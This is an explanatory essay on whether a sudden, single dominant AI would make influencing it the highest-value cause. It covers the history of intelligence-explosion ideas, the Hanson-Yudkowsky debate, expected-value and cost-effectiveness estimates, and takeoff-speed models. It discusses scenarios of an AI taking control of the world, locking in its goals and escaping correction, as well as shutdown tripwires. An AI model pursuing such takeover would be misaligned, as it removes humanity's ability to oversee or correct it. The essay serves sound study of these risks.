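# Would the sudden arrival of one dominant AI make influencing it the most important thing to do?

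## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Since the mid-twentieth century, computer scientists and philosophers have speculated that a machine able to design better machines could set off very rapid progress. Some of them add that a single AI system might emerge from this process more powerful than every government, company and rival system combined. That system's goals would then shape everyone's future. Some people therefore conclude that anyone who wants to do as much good as possible should prioritize influencing the arrival of such a system over addressing disease, poverty, war or climate change.

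### The argument in five steps

Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises and a conclusion.

1. One AI may suddenly outgrow everyone else. With or without its makers, it goes quickly from a minor thing to more powerful than the rest of the world combined. Call this the event.
2. The goals of that AI would then decide the future, because nobody could overrule it.
3. The result would last for a very long time.
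4. Effort beforehand can change what those goals are.
5. People should do whatever has the highest expected value.

Conclusion: influencing the event comes first.

This is a reconstruction. Different people supplied the parts over about half a century, and not all of them drew the conclusion.

The claim relies on the idea of leverage, which is that the same effort can achieve more in some situations than in others. A delegate to a constitutional convention who spends a week on the clause about how judges take office may affect thousands of later cases, while a lobbyist who spends a week on one law affects only that law, which the next parliament can repeal. The delegate can have more influence without being cleverer or working harder. But this advantage depends on facts outside the delegate's control. The convention has to take place, the other delegates have to be open to persuasion, and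 the country has to keep the constitution it adopts. If any of these conditions fails, the delegate could achieve less than the lobbyist.

Value leverage (a label used here for convenience, not an established term) is how much a given amount of effort changes the expected long-run value of the future. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives therefore has an expected value of five lives, the same as saving five people for certain. Anyone who accepts premise 5 must consider these options equally good, and must prefer the gamble if it could save fifty-one lives at the same odds.

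Premise 1 is a stronger claim than the prediction of an intelligence explosion, though the two often appear together. An intelligence explosion is fast growth in AI ability because AI does the work of improving AI. Muehlhauser (2012), who then ran the Singularity Institute, a small research organisation in California, required only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Many programs could do that in many places at about the same time, in which case no single one would rule the rest. An intelligence explosion leads to premise 1 only if it is local, meaning that it happens inside one project rather than across the world.

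The second and third premises use two specialized terms. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. The holder could then set up a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". According to Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify, so a singleton need not be a machine. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, but that opinion covers slow political union as well as a sudden technical lead, so it only partly supports premise 1.

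When one state among many ruins itself, rivals overtake it, its people emigrate, and better-run neighbours serve as a model for reform. Bostrom worried about a bad singleton because it would have no rivals or neighbours, so "all the eggs are in one basket". He added that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton perpetually stable. Lock-in is the general term for an outcome that becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time.

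### Where the pieces came from

Many people contributed to the argument. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, assembled a timeline of its components up to 1993 and concluded that they had developed gradually over many decades as people shared them. As early as 1951, Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.

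The British statistician I. J. Good contributed more than anyone else in the early years. In a 1959 report, which the timeline quotes, he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that it might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, which is an early version of premise 4.

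Three years later, Good (1962) described the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a little more money. They educate it, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a far larger and more economical successor. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He wanted there to be only one such machine in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. Later writers feared this concentration of power, but Good saw it as a safety measure. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to communicate by satellite and join together.

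The most quoted passage comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which Good drafted in 1963 and later writers usually date to 1965. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argues, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Even so, he opens the paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

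Two more items in Muehlhauser's timeline contain parts of the argument that Good's famous paper lacks. A writer named Cade argued in 1966 that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would come to dominate the world, that other nations would therefore have to follow or submit, and that the process would end in one supreme authority over the whole Earth. Cade reached premise 2 through an arms race between states, without assuming a machine that improves itself overnight. In 1970, Good gave an early version of the reasoning from small probabilities. He wrote that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to think about it. On that basis he asked only for an association to study the matter and a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

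In the 1990s the discussion moved to internet mailing lists, where participants spoke of the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and ordinary forecasting fails. Bostrom (1998) argued in a November message that people had reason to care about what comes afterwards, because several paths might be open and which one became real might depend on human choices made before the final moments. He reported in the same message that Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a very young participant, thought the singularity could take care of itself.

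In 2000 Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and by 2001 he was writing about how to design what he called Friendly AI, a system whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way while it rewrites itself. He later recalled that in his "reckless youth" he had assumed that the best outcome was to create the smartest possible mind as soon as possible. He came to believe that a single misstep in building one could be fatal. With this change of view, premise 4 became a research programme with an organisation behind it.

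### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, put numbers on the disagreement in late 2008, when they argued about it for several weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They used "foom" to mean a sudden, local intelligence explosion.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. It plans to take a set of tools that help to improve one another, run them through a private cycle of mutual improvement, and stay closed until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked his readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists considering this business plan. He granted that gains of that size might tempt an investor even if the probability of success were very tiny, but asked what it would take to convince anyone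 that the probability was even that high. The argument therefore requires a reason to believe that success is at least that likely, as well as a willingness to bet on long odds.

Six days later Hanson summarized the two men's views. Both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be thinking about how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

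These figures have been widely repeated since. The second is Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky's view. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky corrected Hanson on who had invented the idea (he credited Good) but gave no number of his own. In a post the same day, he had said that his view of the subject was strong enough only for loose, qualitative conclusions. Hanson's own estimate of 1% covers a narrow scenario and has no date attached. He specified "hand-coded" AI to distinguish it from emulation, the copying of a particular human brain into software, which he expected to arrive first. His estimate does not transfer neatly to the AI of the 2020s, which engineers train on data and which is neither hand-coded nor an emulation.

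From his reading of economic history, Hanson argued that people should watch for a transition some time in the next century to worldwide growth a hundred or a thousand times faster than today's. He took the possibility of an intelligence explosion spread across the world quite seriously, but thought it very unlikely that one project would leave all the others behind.

Hanson later described the disputed claim as a single AI growing within a few weeks from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that the core of his argument did not require that speed and would still hold if the rise took two years. He also described what he called the default case, in which researchers with shallow insight build an AI that alters itself haphazardly. Its values drift until it is clever enough to improve itself without further drift. At that point, he wrote, "its values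 freeze (forever)".

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other. They debated in person in 2011. In 2014, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a much wider readership and popularized the phrase "decisive strategic advantage". Hanson responded with a post titled "I Still Don't Get Foom". LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* includes this post among several later rounds.

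### Some work, more work, or the most important work

People who argue about this tend to conflate three conclusions that need very different amounts of support: that the event deserves some work, that it deserves much more work than it gets, and that working on it is the most important thing anyone can do.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agree that the event deserves some work, even at Hanson's odds, since the world has enough people for a few to study an unlikely catastrophe. Near the end of their debate, Hanson told Yudkowsky that someone should be making such plans, although the chance of needing them was rather small, and that he approved of Yudkowsky doing it. Good's 1970 proposal was similar.

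Whether this scenario deserves much more work depends on how much it already gets, so the answer can change as more people work on it, even if nobody changes their estimate of its probability. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed at roughly this point. Hanson objected that if enough people overestimated the chance of this scenario, it would draw too much attention away from other important ones. He said the same of global warming, which he considered real and worthy of attention but too prominent among worries about the future. He also asked whether the thinking could wait until the problem appeared, since solving an unlikely problem in advance takes a lot of effort. And he observed that Yudkowsky's position was urgent mostly because so few people shared it. If most AI researchers did, he said, governments would probably regulate AI as severely as nuclear weapons.

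If influencing the event is the most important thing anyone can do, it must beat every alternative, which requires all five premises to be true. Weakness in one of them can be enough to defeat the case for a particular project. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, about the Singularity Institute along these lines. In the record published by GiveWell (2011), he treated the institute's work as relevant only if a "hard takeoff", another name for a sudden rise of this sort, happened roughly as the institute imagined. He also saw a good chance that better tools would make work done with the tools of 2011 moot before any such AI existed. The claim is harder still to support if it applies to anyone, because influencing the event could be the best cause for the next gifted mathematician and a poor one for a nurse with no way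 to affect it.

Most people cannot check the first premise themselves. They can suspend judgement or defer, which means accepting a belief or decision because of who holds or makes it, without judging the reasons themselves. Anyone choosing whether to defer to Hanson or Yudkowsky is choosing between probabilities that differ by at least a factor of ten. That difference would matter a lot in deciding whether to work on an ordinary cause, but it may matter very little here, because the value supposedly at stake exceeds that of other causes by much more than a factor of ten.

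## How is the value of influencing the event calculated?

Anyone who wants to put a number on the argument has to multiply three quantities:

value of an effort = p × d × V

Here p is the probability of the event, d is how much the effort raises the chance of a good outcome if the event happens, and V is the difference in value between the good outcome and the bad one.

The formula comes from comparing the future with and without the effort. G is the value of the good outcome, B is the value of the bad one, and g is the chance of the good one if nobody makes the effort. If the event happens without the effort, the future is worth g × G + (1 − g) × B on average. The effort raises the chance of the good outcome from g to g + d, which adds d × (G − B), or d × V. Since the event happens only with probability p, the expected gain is p × d × V.

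This derivation assumes that the effort changes only g, which is sometimes false. A campaign to slow AI down would change p, and so might a conference that makes powerful AI sound exciting. The value of such an effort includes an extra, possibly negative term: the change in p multiplied by the difference in value between a world with the event and a world without it.

The value of working on a danger depends on more than the danger's size. If astronomers found that a nearby star was about to sterilize the Earth, the danger would be enormous, but a donation to prevent it would be worth nothing because d would be zero. Showing that AI could ruin the whole future supports a large V and perhaps a large p, but d needs a separate argument.

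Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes a critic who used an extreme example. Suppose there are 10⁵² future lives to save and someone gives $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If the gift cuts the probability that AI kills everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, it saves 10³⁵ lives in expectation. If it cuts the probability by 10⁻⁶⁵, it saves a ten-trillionth of one life. A donor cannot observe the difference between those two gifts. The critic concluded that such probabilities are "literally just made up".

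### Where the large numbers come from

V is large because it counts people who do not exist yet. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He assumed that the supercluster of galaxies containing the Milky Way has about 10¹³ stars, that an advanced civilization could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human brain takes at most 10¹⁷ operations per second. These figures allow about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century, so each second of delay loses about 10²⁹ lives. Readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person may prefer his lower figure, which assumes 10 billion biological humans per star and gives a loss of more than 10¹³ lives per second.

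Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speeding up technological progress, though these sums seem to favor speed. An existential risk is a threat that would end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades, so whether humanity ever settles space matters far more than when. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million. He wrote that for a utilitarian who counts all lives equally, the instruction to maximize expected utility reduces to "Minimize existential risk!"

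A decade later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom gave a lower figure that leaves out space settlement and minds run on computers. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time, and Earth stays habitable for another billion years, there is room for 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would therefore be worth 100 million lives.

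Both papers cover existential risks in general, so they give no reason to prioritise AI over the others. They also assume that a good outcome would last long enough to contain all those lives, which is open to doubt.

Bostrom also considered the view that only people who exist anyway count. On that view, sudden extinction would matter because each of the six billion people alive in 2003 would lose about 40 years of life on average. He put this on roughly the same scale as poverty, hunger and disease, and called reducing the risk "a very important but not completely dominating concern". Which problem a person should work on would depend on where they could help most. He then qualified this, saying that if there is even a 1% chance that some living people survive to enjoy the settlement of space, the stakes for them alone might be astronomical.

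### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Some donors have $100 million. They believe that the event has a 1% chance of happening (p) and that, if it does, their money would raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points (d), say from 50% to 50.1%. Multiplying p by d gives 0.01 × 0.001, or a 1 in 100,000 chance that their money makes the difference. They could instead give the $100 million to global health charities, which in this example save a life for every $5,000.

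| Lives at stake (V) | Lives saved if d is 0.1 points | Lives saved if d is 0.01 points | Lives saved by ordinary charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ future lives | 100 billion | 10 billion | 20,000 |
| 8 billion living people | 80,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |

If future lives are included, influencing AI is worth five million times as much as the alternative, and cutting d tenfold makes no practical difference. If only living people are included, influencing AI is worth four times as much as the alternative at the higher d, but less than the alternative at the lower one. In that case, the alternative becomes the better choice when d falls below 0.025 percentage points.

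The $5,000 was a round number. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, lists four programmes whose estimated average cost per life saved ranges from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for mosquito nets. At those prices, $100 million saves between about 18,000 and 29,000 lives. The results do not change, since 80,000 is above that range and 8,000 is below it. The break-even point moves to between 0.023 and 0.036 percentage points, depending on the charity. It is hard to see how anyone could know whether a research grant's effect is above or below that point.

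Counting lives also leaves out differences in age. Malaria kills mostly young children, who have more years left than the 40 Bostrom assumed for an average person, so counting years of life would favour the charities somewhat more than the table does.

Some supporters of AI work believe it is better than the alternatives even if future generations are ignored. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* includes rough estimates, counting only current lives, that saving a life costs $375 through AI work and $4,500, or twelve times as much, through charities of the kind GiveWell recommends. But the paper concludes that strongly prioritizing existential risks may still require caring about future people, because the case otherwise depends on unobvious claims about how much anyone can reduce the risks and how much animals count.

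### AI in "The Case for Strong Longtermism"

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of today's most important decisions. AI is one of their main examples. An AI could take over in pursuit of its own goals, or an authoritarian leader could use AI to dominate the world and later hand control to an AI successor. Either regime might last as long as civilization does.

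They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction or worse over the coming century. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The spending would therefore reduce the total risk by at least 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. They convert this reduction into lives using three estimates of the expected number of future beings.

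| Expected future beings | Lives saved per $100 on AI | Lives saved per $100 on mosquito nets |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 0.025 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 | 0.025 |

Even on the restricted estimate, which excludes space settlement and digital minds, AI comes out 4,000 times better than nets.

Greaves and MacAskill do not estimate p and d separately. Their 0.1% covers slow catastrophes as well as sudden ones, so it is not an estimate of the event's probability. But the product of their two inputs can be used in place of p × d to check the invented example. The donors in that example bought a one-in-100,000 change for $100 million, a tenth of what it would cost at the paper's rate. After the tenfold cut in d, the two rates are identical.

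On these inputs, if only living people count, spending on AI risk saves fewer lives per dollar than buying mosquito nets. A billion dollars spent on AI risk would save 80,000 living people, or one for every $12,500, compared with the paper's estimate of about $4,000 per life for nets. This does not refute Greaves and MacAskill, who set out to show the importance of the far future and chose cautious inputs. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% instead of 0.1%, the cost per life falls to $250, far below that of nets. Greaves and MacAskill cite 5% as the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers.

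No survey supports the other input, d. They say there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and the 1% is their own judgement. They also show that their conclusion would fail if there were only 10¹⁴ future people, the risk were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk. In that case, $100 would save a thousandth of a life, and bed nets would be better. They consider this combination unreasonable but admit that this is contentious. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether people acting now can steer the outcome at all, and d is the input with the least evidence.

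### Rivals that threaten the same future

Against malaria nets, a large V decides almost everything. Against another threat to the whole future, it decides very little. Suppose the alternative is work on engineered pandemics, and that a bad enough pandemic would destroy the same future as a bad AI. The value of the AI work divided by the value of the pandemic work is

(p × d × V for AI) ÷ (p × d × V for pandemics)

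and V appears on both sides, so it cancels. A future of 10²⁴ lives makes both kinds of work ten billion times more valuable than a future of 10¹⁴ does, and leaves their order unchanged. Only p and d can put AI first.

Greaves and MacAskill do not make this comparison themselves, but their figures support the point. They put the risk of extinction from a pandemic in the next century at about 1 in 22,000 and assume that $250 billion would remove 1% of it. On their three estimates of the future, $100 would then save 200 million lives, 200 lives or 0.02 of a life. The corresponding figures for AI are 5,000 times as large in all three cases.

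Most of that factor comes from the difference in assumed costs. The assumed AI risk is about 22 times the pandemic risk, but the assumed cost of removing 1% of it is 250 times lower. The $250 billion for pandemics is a very conservative figure, at the top of the expected range, for strengthening health systems generally, with no special focus on extinction. The $1 billion for AI is the philosophers' own estimate for well-targeted work. A well-targeted biosecurity programme might close a good part of the gap. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* estimates $1,000 per current life for pandemics and $375 for AI, which shrinks the advantage of AI from a factor of 5,000 to less than three.

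V cancels exactly only if both threats put the same thing at stake, and they may not. A pandemic could kill everyone and leave nobody behind, while a bad outcome of the event might leave a vast population of AIs, and Greaves and MacAskill think it plausible that such beings would matter morally. The loss would be smaller than in extinction if the AIs' lives went well, and larger if they were miserable. The stars are at stake in both cases, so anyone who wants to put AI first because of its stakes has to argue about what a world of AIs would be like rather than how many stars there are.

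### The next dollar and the average dollar

A donor needs to know what one more donation would do. This marginal value can differ greatly from the average value of the money already spent.

For example, NASA started the Spaceguard Survey in 1996 to find large objects that might hit the Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and had found over 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre across. On their main estimate of the future, Greaves and MacAskill calculate that each $100 spent was worth 500 million lives. Most of the search is now done, and completing it for asteroids more than ten kilometres wide might cost a further $1.2 billion. Each $100 of that would be worth about 300,000 lives, more than 1,600 times less, even though the threat and V are the same in both calculations. On the restricted estimate, the earlier spending did more good per dollar than mosquito nets do, but the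 further spending would do less.

Neglectedness is how little effort a problem already gets. It affects d rather than having its own term in the formula, because early money goes to the best opportunities and later money goes to the rest. Greaves and MacAskill call neglectedness crucial to their argument. When they wrote, they could find only one major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, and it spent less than $30 million a year on them. They were unsure whether their thesis would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best work for the long term.

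Their figures therefore reflect the time when they were made. Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, still considers the field neglected. Writing for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, she estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI, far fewer than work on climate change. This is a reason to think that d remains fairly high for one more person. But a headcount measures only how crowded a field is, so someone still has to show that the next few thousand people would have something useful to do.

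An estimate of the value of spending the next $1 billion is a poor guide to the value of spending the next $1 trillion. Greaves and Tarsney discuss this limit in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*. They distinguish minimal longtermism, which the standard arguments support, from expansive longtermism, which holds that the far future would still dominate decisions after substantial new investment. They reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

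"Most important" can mean something different for a society than for a person. A society allocating all its resources uses up the best opportunities in each field as it spends, so it should move money into AI work only until the next dollar there does no more good than it would elsewhere. Even if AI deserves the largest share, most people will still be doing other things. One donor with $10,000 hardly changes the returns in any field, so she can give all of it to whichever field is best at the moment, though her answer may change when other donors move their money.

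Greaves and MacAskill think that estimates of what large sums achieve can be scaled down to individual donations roughly in proportion. If $1 billion cuts the chance of a disaster by 1 in 120,000, they reason, $10,000 cuts it by 1 in 12 billion. This scaling would fail if a field needed a minimum amount of money before it achieved anything. They consider diminishing returns more likely, since sensible donors fund the best projects first.

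They apply similar reasoning to a graduate who can train either as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher. But the value of labour, unlike that of money, depends on who provides it, so a gifted mathematician and a nurse may agree about p and V and still have very different values of d. Qureshi's wording allows for this difference. She calls the challenges of advanced AI the most pressing problems facing humanity, but tells her readers only that working on them "may be your best opportunity" to do good.

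### Eight lives per dollar

The best-known attempt to calculate the value of a particular donation is Anna Salamon's talk at the Singularity Institute's 2009 annual conference, "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation". Salamon, who worked at the institute, concluded that people should think hard about the benefits and risks, and should fund AI research and the Singularity Institute. A correspondent for The New Atlantis (2009) noted two of her inputs, a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion affected lives, and found the exercise "especially silly".

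About twelve minutes in, Salamon valued half a day of someone's time at something like 800 lives, and added: "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." That makes eight lives per dollar, the number that people remembered. It came up again two years later in a discussion beneath a fundraising appeal from the Singularity Institute (2011), which hoped to raise $250,000. At Salamon's rate, that sum would have saved two million people. The appeal quoted the investor Peter Thiel, one of the institute's donors, calling it "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". One reader promised to give his money to the institute if the figure was true. Another thought that a rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong.

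A simple check gives the second reader some support. A 7% chance of losing 7 billion people is an expected loss of 490 million lives. If every dollar saved eight of them, about $61 million would eliminate the danger from AI. Few people would believe that, so the eight-lives figure can apply at most to the first money spent. It was a marginal estimate for a very small organisation, and can't be used to work out how much the world should spend.

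*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* gives another estimate of this kind. It starts from a 10% risk from AI and supposes that 100 good papers, at $100,000 each, would persuade the 30% of researchers who do not take safety seriously but could be convinced. Each dollar would then cut the risk by three in a billion. The paper multiplies this by 7 billion living people and reports a little over two lives saved per dollar, though its author is "instantly suspicious of the model". The correct product is 21, and a tenfold error like this is easy to miss when nobody knows roughly what the answer should be.

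Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell questioned the inputs over several years. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he accepted that the risks and benefits of AI could be enormous, but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for a donor. In a 2011 exchange published by GiveWell, Jaan Tallinn suggested to him that the institute might develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that shut an AI down if it departs from expected behaviour. Tallinn granted that the value of such tools was hard to assess because nobody knew how soon anyone would need them. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue. That August, GiveWell (2011) also published his statistical objection to taking rough estimates literally.

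His fullest criticism came the next year and was about d, in particular whether it was above zero. Karnofsky (2012) did not dismiss the stakes, and called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy.

Karnofsky asked his readers to imagine that the institute succeeds. It builds a vastly superhuman AI with goals that the institute believes are friendly, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent people with relevant experience check the proof. He still put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way. If he was right, even complete success would give the world less than a 10% chance of a good outcome. A donor would have to lower that figure further to allow for the chance that the institute never gets that far, then compare the result with the chance of a good outcome without the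 institute.

He also thought that the institute was neglecting a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, displays the best route, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent instead carries out whatever action it scores highest. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default and believed that the institute was increasing the danger by encouraging people to build agents. On that view, d is negative, and a larger V makes a donation more harmful. He also saw no specific evidence that the institute's staff were suited to the tasks they had set themselves.

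Karnofsky concluded that withholding money from the institute was probably better for the institute's mission than giving, though he did not think it should have no funding at all. Muehlhauser, by then its executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or mistaken in ways the institute had not yet explained clearly in writing.

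## How likely is it that one AI suddenly outgrows everyone else?

Karnofsky's doubts were about d, but a donor also needs to estimate p, which is the chance of a surge in AI ability multiplied by the chance that a surge leaves a single winner. The second factor is needed because a surge shared by every large laboratory would leave nobody in charge. If someone thinks a surge has a 30% chance of happening, and that a surge would have a 5% chance of leaving a single winner, their p is 1.5%.

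### Why Yudkowsky expected it to be fast

An AI that improved its own design would also become a better designer, whereas people have improved their tools for thousands of years with brains that have hardly changed. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) thought the turning point would come by the time an AI could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably well before. After that, he expected one improvement to lead to another until the AI was close to the limits of its hardware. He expected the intelligence explosion to be local partly because he thought a well-designed mind would need less data and computing than a human, so a few programmers could teach it without much help from the wider world.

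Yudkowsky treated the rise of human brains as an earlier takeover of the world. A human brain follows the same basic plan as a chimpanzee's and is only a few times larger, yet humans run the planet and chimpanzees survive where humans let them. If such a small change in design made such a large difference, a small improvement in an AI might too. But the comparison leaves out how slowly humans took over. People had modern brains for many thousands of years before anyone farmed, and much of their advantage comes from knowledge they pass on to one another. An AI could pick up that knowledge quickly by reading, but its rivals could do the same.

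Yudkowsky also argued that, given the speed of computers, it would be a coincidence if self-improvement took between a week and a century, a pace that people could follow. A processor that performs two billion steps a second gets through about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, a range he called a narrow window. A process might instead need 10¹⁰ steps, which takes five seconds, or 10²⁵, which takes more than a hundred million years. This argument works only if the pace of self-improvement depends on processor steps, and not on waiting for an experiment, a training run or a new factory.

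A reader objected beneath the post that a program can improve one part of itself and then get stuck. Software that learns to tidy up its own loops will run a little faster, but it can't use that skill to improve further. Yudkowsky replied that he had already made this point with the example of compilers (programs that translate code for a machine) that optimize their own code. Both therefore accepted that some self-improvement stops almost at once, but they disagreed about how much each improvement would help with the next.

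### Hanson's counterexample

The closest real project Hanson could find to UberTool, his imaginary company, was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help people make better tools, and he then led a team that did it. In 1968 the team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext, to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart had understood the computer, the most powerful invention of his century, years before almost anyone else, and his tools improved one another in unusually tight feedback loops.

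Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. According to Hanson's account in Hanson and Yudkowsky, the team's tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software at the time would have changed much. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mostly on architecture, and architecture mostly on deep insights. He thought Engelbart failed because the project's output did too little to increase its capacity to produce more.

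Hanson counted no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Most bursts run out quickly, and a small project needs many doublings to match everyone else. If it starts with a millionth of the world's resources, it needs about twenty, even if nobody else grows. If its burst ends after five, it has 32 millionths.

### The returns condition

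Whether a burst runs out depends largely on how many times software doubles when the total research effort spent on it doubles. Eth and Davidson (2025) call this number r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They use "software" to mean everything about an AI system except its chips, and software doubles when the same chips can do twice as much cognitive work.

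Once AI does all the research, growth accelerates if r is above 1. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. This larger workforce finishes the next doubling sooner than the last if it requires less than twice as much work, and later if it requires more.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two AIs need three months to write the six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write the eighteen, so progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps growing. Suppose instead that each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the one before. The second doubling then takes a month and a half, and the third takes little more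 than a month. If this continued forever, the doubling times would add up to eight months, and progress in the model would become infinite at that point. In reality, physical limits would reduce r before then.

The table shows five doublings at different values of r, starting with one that takes 30 days. The top and bottom rows use Eth and Davidson's examples, and the two middle rows apply the same formula.

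| r | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Days taken by doublings one to five | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 |
| 1 | 2 times | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 30, 27, 24, 21, 19 | 121 |
| 3 | 1.3 times | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | 73 |

In every row, software becomes 32 times better in less than a year, so progress can be fast for a while even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson think a roughly thirtyfold gain in a year might be similar to the recent pace of the best systems, which also benefit from more and better chips. The next five doublings would take more than three and a half years if r stayed at 0.7, but about a week if it stayed at 3.

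The 30-day figure is itself a guess. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months when they wrote, and suggest that automated researchers might cut this to a month or two. They reason that training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so the chips that train a leading system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. They expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first AI to match a human expert might have to think for thousands of seconds to equal one second of the expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do only the work of a few thousand people.

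### What is r?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not supported. One of his reasons is that new ideas become harder to find. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives his example of Moore's law, the observation that hardware capacity doubles roughly every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the industry kept up this pace only by putting vastly more money and labour into research, and by one leading estimate the productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold.

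Even with this steep fall, r stays above 1. Over those 43 years hardware doubled about 21 times. Because productivity fell eighteen-fold, keeping up the same pace took about eighteen times as much effort, or a little over four doublings. Dividing 21 by that gives an r of about 5. There was no explosion because people were still doing the research, and better chips did little to increase their number. If AI were doing the research, returns could diminish this much and still allow an explosion.

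Thorstad's objection is stronger if intelligence, rather than computing power, has to double. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that improving an AI would become easier as it grew more powerful, and he relied partly on the record of Moore's law. A separate *Summary* of Thorstad's paper reports his reply that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. If he is right, an r based on computing power is too high for predicting gains in intelligence.

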